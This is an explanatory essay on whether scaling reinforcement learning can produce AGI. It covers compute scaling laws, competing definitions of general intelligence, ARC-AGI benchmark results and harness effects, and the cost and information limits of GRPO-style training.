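# Can Artificial General Intelligence Be Reached by Scaling Reinforcement Learning? The Methods, the Costs and the Disagreement

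## Background: what is being scaled

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Since 2024, the companies behind large language models, the systems that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have rapidly increased the amount of computation they use for RL. Some researchers expect this scaling to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Others expect the returns to shrink, or the training to become unaffordable, well before that point.

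"Scaling" means keeping a method roughly the same and using more compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Developers can use more of it for pretraining, for RL, or to let the finished model reason for longer.

### Pretraining

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. The model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, determine what it writes. Pretraining sets these parameters by having the model repeatedly guess the next token in a very large collection of text. After each batch of guesses, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually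 came next more probable.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to show how the guesses are scored. The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is the loss on that token. A probability of 1 in 2 gives a loss of 0.7, 1 in 10 gives 2.3, and 1 in 100 gives 4.6. The model's pretraining loss is its average loss per token over text it has not seen, and lower is better.

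Predicting the next line of a proof or a program well requires knowing a good deal of mathematics or programming. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, saying that most other techniques in modern AI are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. This training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions or work through hard problems.

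### Counting compute, and what a tenfold increase buys

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave a rule of thumb that is still used. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, with 2 to make the prediction and about 4 to work out how to adjust the parameters. Total pretraining compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) puts most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 below 10²⁶ FLOP.

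A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates performance to compute, data or model size. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. The general form is

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C the compute, L∞ a floor that no amount of compute gets below, A a constant and α the exponent that sets how fast the loss falls. The 2020 fit left out the floor and put α at about 0.050 for compute, provided developers divide the compute well between model size and data. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a millionfold increase.

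Charts of such results nearly always use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. When compute is plotted on this scale, a straight rising line means that each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. Each further gain of that size therefore takes ten times as much compute as the one before. In the table below, the starting values and test scores are invented, but the rate at which the loss falls comes from the 2020 fit.

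| Total compute | Extra compute for this step | Pretraining loss | Score on an imaginary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 3.00 | 40% |
| 10 | 9 | 2.67 | 50% |
| 100 | 90 | 2.38 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 2.12 | 70% |

The last ten points on the test take 900 of the 1,000 units, so a reader could fairly conclude from the chart that progress had not slowed at all, or from the amount spent that it had nearly stopped.

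Scaling laws are also less general than the name suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats them as local fits, since different experimental conditions give different slopes. The 2020 work advised developers to put most of any new compute into larger models and only a little into more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, fitted more than 400 training runs and found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the earlier error to extrapolation from the early part of training runs, and gives the corrected rule as about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla followed that rule and did better across a wide range of tests than Gopher, an earlier model four times its size trained with the same compute. A better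 recipe can therefore substitute for more compute, and a curve fitted under one recipe may not hold under another. RL needs its own measurements, because a curve fitted to pretraining does not predict how RL will scale.

### Reinforcement learning

RL starts from the base model. Kaplan's 2026 article describes it as the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. At first, people did most of the scoring, rewarding the answers they liked. Developers have since turned increasingly to RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program does the scoring. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 overview for general readers, compares RLVR to a gym where models practice tasks with clear right answers, such as coding problems and mathematical proofs, and their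 answers are checked automatically.

Suppose the task is a competition problem whose answer is 204. The model writes several attempts, each perhaps thousands of tokens long, and a program checks whether each one ends with 204. Training then makes the token choices in the correct attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the score, is called an episode.

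In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, the model learns from its own attempts, so it can in principle find methods that nobody wrote down. Generating those attempts takes time and compute before any learning happens. The model typically gets a score only once per episode, whereas pretraining supplies a correct answer at every token. RLVR also needs tasks that a program can check, so it suits mathematics and code much better than, say, running a school.

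Researchers disagree about how much RL adds to what the base model already has. Raschka summarizes the common view, which is that pretraining gives the model knowledge and the later stages let it access that knowledge. On this view, the two kinds of training complement each other, and RL would have little knowledge to draw on in a weak base model.

### Compute at the time of use

A trained model uses compute every time someone asks it something. This inference compute grows with the number of tokens the model writes. By the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP to write an answer of 200 tokens. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, including failed attempts and corrections, the same answer takes about a hundred times as much compute.

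Another way to spend inference compute is to run the model many times and choose among the results. OpenAI's first "reasoning model", o1, averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, with one try at each problem. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that taking the most common answer among 64 tries raised this to 83%, and that using a learned scoring function to pick from 1,000 tries raised it to 93%. The 19-point gain required about a thousand times the compute on each problem.

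Inference and RL are hard to separate in practice. RL taught o1 to make good use of long reasoning, and because an RL episode consists largely of running the model, longer reasoning also makes training more expensive. A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over all the model's users, but it pays for inference on every question.

### The "Bitter Lesson"

Much of the confidence in scaling draws on *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL. The essay looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods which make use of computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". According to the essay, researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which improves for a while and then stalls. Eventually a program with less built-in knowledge and far more computation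 overtakes it.

Sutton's cases come from four fields. The chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Twenty years later, successful Go programs also relied on search, and they learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on facts about words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from images replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Pretraining and RL are both forms of learning, and *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, interprets o1's long reasoning as the search that had been missing.

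People often read more into the essay than it says. It does not mention language models or AGI, and it grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term". It gives no rate at which abilities improve with compute, so readers cannot use it to work out how much compute a given ability needs. It attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation, which gives weaker support to a strategy that requires spending to multiply.

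In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years. Patel pointed out that many people cite the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton was unsure whether these models are an example of the lesson. They use enormous computation, but they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, and Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. People who want to put much more compute into today's models can therefore cite the essay, and so can people who regard those models as the next hand-built approach to stall.

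### A short history

RL had its first successes in games. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, learned by playing and reached the level of the best human players. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was largely a scaled-up version of the same process with a new approach to search. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned without any human games. Gwern's bibliography, *‘RL scaling’ directory*, lists results for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 in 2019 and for the full set of Atari benchmark games in 2020. These systems were specialists, a point that still comes up in argument. Ord, in an essay for Oxford AIGI, describes an agent that was superhuman at Go but could not have played tic-tac-toe against a child.

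Language models got their breadth from pretraining. By Ord's account, OpenAI increased its pretraining compute by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-4 in 2023, while keeping its method more or less the same. The parameter count rose from 1.5 billion in GPT-2 to 175 billion in GPT-3. OpenAI used roughly ten times as much compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, then quietly retired it.

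OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and reported that its performance rose steadily both with more RL and with more time to think. o1 averaged 74% on the AIME, compared with 12% for the company's previous model, GPT-4o. Later models have scored far higher, but these results persuaded the industry to pursue reasoning models. OpenAI followed with o3 and GPT-5, and other developers built reasoning models of their own. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on the group's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale, grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI links this loosely to reasoning models and RL. The link can only be loose because the estimated change of pace came five months before o1 was announced.

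Pretraining is also producing gains again. OpenAI's base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3, as the blogger thezvi (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* from figures the company published in November 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The leading models of late 2026 therefore rely on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits both. The model it describes scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

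In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now shares the top spot. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees.

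### Three questions that get run together

People who argue about whether "scaling RL works" are often answering different questions. One is whether more RL compute still brings gains, which developers can measure by training with more compute and checking whether the scores level off. The other is whether anyone can afford to keep going, which depends on the prices of chips and electricity, how fast methods improve, and what customers will pay. The answers can differ, as in the table's imaginary test, where scores rise by ten points at every step with no sign of a plateau, but a developer could still run out of money at the fourth.

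Whether scaling RL would be enough to reach AGI is a separate question. Transformer reports that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, but the same article quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling language models alone will not lead to human-level AI. Both claims could be true, because a model could keep improving at everything a program can check and still be poor at work that nobody knows how to score, or at learning a new job as it goes along. Ord takes roughly this view, granting that RL produces great depth in the areas developers train on but doubting that it produces breadth. How much a lack of breadth would matter depends on how much of it a system needs to count as "general".

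## How much "general intelligence" is taken to include

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI, because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and pick up a task from a few examples. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reviews this claim and eight other definitions. A much stricter definition, listed in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires AI to beat the smartest people at every cognitive skill. By the first definition, scaling had produced AGI before developers put much compute into RL, while models could take over most office work and still not meet the second.

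Four definitions between those extremes use quite different standards. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, uses paid work as its standard. Morris and colleagues grade systems by how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks. Chollet (2019) defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the full range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult.

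| Definition | What counts as reaching it | Physical work | Learning new things after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Morris and colleagues | Matching at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Not necessary | Necessary |
| Chollet | Matching people's efficiency at learning unfamiliar skills | Not ruled out, but absent from Chollet's tests | The core of the definition |
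| Hendrycks and colleagues | Scoring 100% across ten mental abilities | Left out on purpose | Necessary, as one of the ten |

### Paid work

OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, and it does not mention physical work. Nursing, building, cooking and cleaning are economically valuable, so a literal reading would seem to require capable robots. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. That is weak evidence, because a company can drop a line of research without changing its long-term goal. The Charter does not mention learning either, although a system that forgot each day's corrections would have trouble outperforming an employee who had been in the job for six months.

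Morris and colleagues like the Charter's focus on what a system can do rather than how it works, but object that economic value may not capture parts of what people mean by intelligence, such as artistic creativity. They also point out that law or custom might keep a system out of a job it is able to do. An overview by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, includes an even more commercial definition, under which AGI is reached when a system generates $100 billion in profits. A company could reach that figure with a very good narrow product, or miss it with a general one if competitors charged less.

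Nobody has shown that the models of late 2026 meet the Charter's standard. OpenAI has its own test of professional tasks, GDPval, but published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October article in EconoTimes (2026). In Hong's trial at Epoch AI, none of six models met the standard for employees. This suggests that models fall short of the Charter's standard too, but the trial covered only one organization's work.

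### Levels and profiles

Morris and colleagues define five levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. An "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who already have the skill being tested, so only fluent, literate adults count when the task is writing English. To reach a level, a system must meet its threshold on most tasks and be able to learn new ones.

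Morris and colleagues consider the "Competent" level the best match for many existing definitions of AGI, but they place OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at "Exceptional". People who agree about what a model can do could therefore still disagree about whether it is AGI.

In 2023 the same team rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging". Rating today's models properly would require a standard set of tasks, which does not yet exist. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes how to build one. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). Testers would give private tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education, a less demanding comparison group than skilled adults. A system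 that fell behind people in even one faculty would lack human generality. So far the published profiles are of hypothetical systems, and the paper reports large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

Hendrycks and colleagues have scored AI models using a framework based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities using more than a century of test results. They score ten abilities out of 10 points each and count a total of 100 as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it.

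Mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning account for 13 of the 30 points gained between the two models. RL with checkable answers suits both areas, though the scores don't show how much of the gain came from RL rather than other changes. Memory storage contributed nothing to the gain. A model that scored zero on memory storage and perfectly on everything else would reach only 90, so on this definition scaling RL is enough only if it somehow produces lasting memory too.

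These results end with GPT-5, which several newer models have since overtaken, so they do not show where the field stands now. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which checks claims of AGI against different families of definitions, concludes that the systems tested in 2025 do not meet this one, because it requires parity across the whole profile. The paper also notes that Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. They do say that they are measuring human-level ability and not specialized job skills, so a model could pass their test and still be a poor accountant, or fail it despite being able to do most accounting work.

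### Efficient learning

Chollet distinguishes intelligence from skill. He defines intelligence as the rate at which a system turns experience into new skill, after allowing for what it knew at the start and how much the new task differs from anything it has met. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a developer can give a system skill at a task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. ARC Prize, which runs Chollet's tests, therefore accepts the economic definition of AGI as a useful goal but not as a measure of intelligence.

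Driving shows how far apart the two measures can be. The Transformer overview says its author qualified for a Florida license after 50 supervised hours at the wheel, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Both can drive, but Waymo's system has had far more experience. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, since its cars keep adding miles long after they can drive, and a teenager starts with years of practice at seeing and moving. Chollet's definition requires an allowance for that kind of head start, which is one reason it is hard to apply outside a carefully designed test.

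Under Chollet's definition, using RL to train a model on thousands of accounting problems may make it excellent at accounting without making it more intelligent. It would be more intelligent only if it then needed less experience than before to become competent in a field its developers had not trained it on.

Yann LeCun objects to the term AGI itself. In LeCun's view, human intelligence is a set of specialized abilities that seems general only because we rarely notice the problems we cannot solve, so "human-level AI" is a better name for the goal. Chollet similarly points out that people are very good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest route. Chollet concludes that "general" only makes sense relative to some range of tasks. The objection is sound, but it barely affects the four definitions here, because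 they all already use people as the standard of comparison. It also leaves open which human abilities should count.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this kind of learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on basic ideas that people acquire very early in life, not on language or schooling. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private set, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but is harder for machines. At least two members of the public with no special training solved each of its puzzles.

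Scores on the second version rose quickly. In December 2025 the best competition entry scored 24%, and the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry a year later reached 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games that come with no instructions. Players receive a 64 × 64 grid of colored cells and a list of permitted actions, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They have to discover the rules and the aim by trial and error. Scoring compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number taken by people seeing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline, so 50% does not mean that a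 model solved half the games.

ARC Prize now reports two scores for some models, each using a different harness, the software that controls what information a model receives and retains. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
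|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Some of this rise came from better software around the models rather than better models. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary from July, called that model's 7.8% "scandalous". Later the same month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the official harness for discarding what the model had worked out. Zeng and colleagues got a larger gain with a harness that made GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program and test them. Its score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. They reran the weaker games at a higher setting and kept the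 better result, which inflates the figure a little, but the model itself was unchanged.

GPT-6 Astra also did better in the adapted harness. It scored 96.7% there with its reasoning effort set to "none", according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. Keeping its earlier work helped much more than thinking longer about each move. But models also improved under the standard conditions, from 7.78% to 81.2% in about five months.

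If general intelligence is defined by performance, the adapted result comes close to fully meeting the standard. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, tools included, because that is what people will use. They admit that this is a little like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. But the result covers only one kind of game, with fixed rules and a definite end, and the Charter and the cognitive profiles require far more.

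If general intelligence is defined by efficiency, the result is more impressive than skeptics expected. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so within these games it learned from less experience than people needed. Before the launch, ARC Prize had predicted that action counts would continue to separate people from machines, and it acknowledges that they no longer do.

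The model's prior knowledge is harder to judge, because a person and a language model start with different knowledge and an action count doesn't measure earlier training. Narrow training can achieve some success on these tests. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Efficiency can also be measured in money. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted. Cost may not be an obstacle for long, however. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard in nine hours, using an open model and one graphics card. Frieder used RL in one of the selected entries for each test, but credits the results to many design and training choices together.

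ARC-AGI also leaves out most of what people mean by learning on the job. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether models can reuse the rules they infer in ARC-AGI-1, notes that "skill acquisition" here means working out a rule within one task. It does not mean continual learning, in which a system gains lasting skills from use without losing old ones. Frieder's agents saved the rules they confirmed in files, but their parameters did not change as they played. Whether saving good files counts as learning again depends on the definition.

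### Moving the goal, or narrowing it

People who think AGI is close often accuse skeptics of moving the goal each time a machine reaches it. The ARC series seems to be a good example, though some movement is expected because ARC Prize picks tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Models have nearly solved the first two versions and reached 100% on the third. Faisal reports that a fourth, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can invent new ideas.

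ARC Prize can fairly say that it has replaced a worn-out test without changing the goal. Chollet's definition has been in print since 2019, and ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The fourth version may be harder to defend this way, because inventing something new differs from learning a skill efficiently and is not easy for most people either. If ARC Prize comes to treat invention as a condition for AGI, it will have changed the goal as well as the test.

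The charge applies less to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims. In 2022 he proposed five tasks for judging AGI, including understanding a film, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. He asks for the same sort of breadth in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), where he praises the model but denies that success on ARC-AGI proves AGI, and expects the model to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

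Skeptics reply that developers narrow the goal until their products fit it. The evidence against OpenAI is fairly direct. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the company declared the AGI era on the strength of the 99.9% score. That score measures how well a model plays unfamiliar games, while the company's Charter is about paid work. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also uses looser wording, describing systems "generally smarter than humans" without mentioning autonomy or work. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) observed that the new principles the company published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the Charter had.

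Not every narrow definition of AGI is self-serving. Hendrycks and colleagues, most of whom work outside the big AI companies, leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the body it controls. Morris and colleagues also leave them out, though they grant that physical ability makes a system more general and that some cognitive tasks may require experience of the physical world. They also observe that AI's physical abilities lag behind its other abilities. Whatever the reason, excluding physical skills makes AGI considerably easier to reach by scaling today's language models, because those models are least equipped for physical tasks.

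## How reinforcement learning turns computation and time into skill

However many abilities a definition of AGI demands, RL produces them by repeating one short cycle of attempts, scores and adjustments, often thousands of times. Each cycle uses compute and time, and the model learns only a limited amount from it. When tasks are longer, each cycle uses more compute and time, and the model learns less from it.

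### One training step

Most developers of open models now use some version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The "group" is the set of attempts a model makes at the same task. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on an early open reasoning model, gives the settings for a version with 32 billion parameters. At each training step, the model learned from 512 attempts, 16 at each of 32 questions, with up to 32,768 tokens per attempt.

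Take the competition problem whose answer is 204, and say that 4 of the 16 attempts get it right. The checking program gives those four a score of 1 and the other twelve a score of 0, for an average of 0.25. GRPO then converts each score into an advantage, which measures how well an attempt did compared with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's scores, in this case 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58. Correct attempts get a larger advantage when they are rarer, so if only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been +3.87.

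The training software then changes the parameters by roughly this amount:

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · (1/Tᵢ) · Σₜ ∇ log p(token t of attempt i)

In this formula, θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size, G for the number of attempts in the group and Tᵢ for the number of tokens in attempt i. The last term, ∇ log p, is the change to the parameters that most quickly raises the probability of a token the model wrote, given everything before it. Multiplying this term by the advantage makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

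The full method also limits changes to the model in two ways. Developers often make several updates from one batch of attempts, so GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it, and gives no further credit once the ratio between them passes a set limit. It also penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a false start, the update makes the false start more likely too. The method relies on averaging to correct this, because useless tokens should turn up about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones.

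When every attempt in a group succeeds, or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small reasoning model, notes more generally that only some of the prompts and attempts in an update of this kind provide a useful contrast, but the developer pays for all of them.

### What a critic changes

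An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, alongside the model. The critic predicts the eventual score of an unfinished attempt. If the predicted score drops from 0.6 to 0.2 after a certain line of algebra, PPO can make that line less likely even when the attempt eventually succeeds. GRPO cannot assign credit to individual steps in this way. But the critic takes a lot of memory and compute because it is typically about as large as the model, according to *DeepSeekMath*. Its predictions can also be wrong.

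*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs for Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Most runs trained tiny networks to control a simulated pendulum or running robot. The other 96 trained either a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics or a 4-billion-parameter one on command-line tasks.

PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. On the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 and used about a quarter of the compute. PPO took 91 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computation, and GRPO took 342. With 2,048 attempts per update, the two methods performed equally well, and GRPO used 18–29% less compute.

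Wei and colleagues explain this by separating noise from bias. Any limited set of attempts gives only a rough estimate of the best direction in which to move the parameters. A critic reduces the noise in that estimate, but its mistakes can also push the estimate consistently the wrong way. Using more attempts averages out the noise and does nothing about the bias. They approximate the agreement between the estimated and the true direction as

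agreement ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

where an agreement of 1 would mean that the directions are identical. B is the number of attempts, ν measures the noise, and c is the best agreement that any number of attempts could reach. For the simulated running robot, the noise under GRPO rose from 144 on tasks of 5 actions to 4,032 on tasks of 200 actions. With 512 attempts, the formula then gives 88% of the best possible agreement on the short tasks and only 34% on the long ones. So longer tasks tend to need more attempts per update as well as more tokens per attempt.

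The exact points at which GRPO caught up may not hold for the largest models. Each command-line setting had only one training run, and the critics had an advantage because they could see reference solutions or the tests used for grading. The basic trade-off is easier to trust because it appeared in all three kinds of task and is consistent with the measured noise.

### What a step costs in compute

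The rule of thumb from pretraining also applies here, so generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes about 6N. N counts only the active parameters, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens each add up to 160,000 tokens. Generating them takes 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and training on them takes 9.6 × 10¹⁶, for a total of about 1.3 × 10¹⁷. Attempts of a million tokens each would take a hundred times as much compute.

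DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which learned to reason through RL alone, for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. The table applies that schedule to the imaginary model with 100 billion active parameters.

| Tokens per attempt | One task (16 attempts) | One step (32 tasks) | 10,400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 4.3 × 10²² FLOP |
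| 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 4.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Even the larger total is only about 4% of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. But the rule of thumb leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, so very long attempts take more computation than it predicts. It also leaves out the computers that run an agent's programs and any extra attempts needed to overcome the noise.

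FLOP counts also understate how much time generation takes. By the rule of thumb, generation should account for a quarter of the computation. In the command-line runs by Wei and colleagues it took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time, and *BatchGen* (2026), which describes a system for running models in bulk, reports 60–80% of training time. Generation is slow because a model writes one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the parameters from memory again for each one. They spend much of their time moving data instead of calculating. Once an attempt is finished, the training software can process all its tokens together.

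Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Libra*, timed generation and training on a 32-billion-parameter model. When attempts grew from about 1,000 tokens to 32,000, generation time rose 95-fold, from 30 seconds to 2,850, while training time rose only 3.9-fold, from 135 seconds to 527. As tasks get longer, developers therefore spend a growing share of their GPU time generating attempts rather than training on them.

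### How much a score can teach

In the essay for Oxford AIGI, Ord objects that the model gets very little information in return. One bit of information settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so pretraining can teach at most that much per token. A model that already predicts text well learns less from each token, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

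A pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit of information for a whole attempt. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and a millionth of a bit per token for an attempt of a million tokens. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 needed about a million output tokens for tasks that take people an hour and a half. He estimates that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

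Even one bit is the best case, which requires the model to succeed half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the score carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. A model that nearly always fails learns almost nothing from failing again. The table gives this figure for several success rates, along with the chance that a GRPO group of 16 attempts is wasted because every attempt gets the same score.

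| Share of attempts that succeed | Bits per score, at most | Chance that a group of 16 teaches nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 98% |

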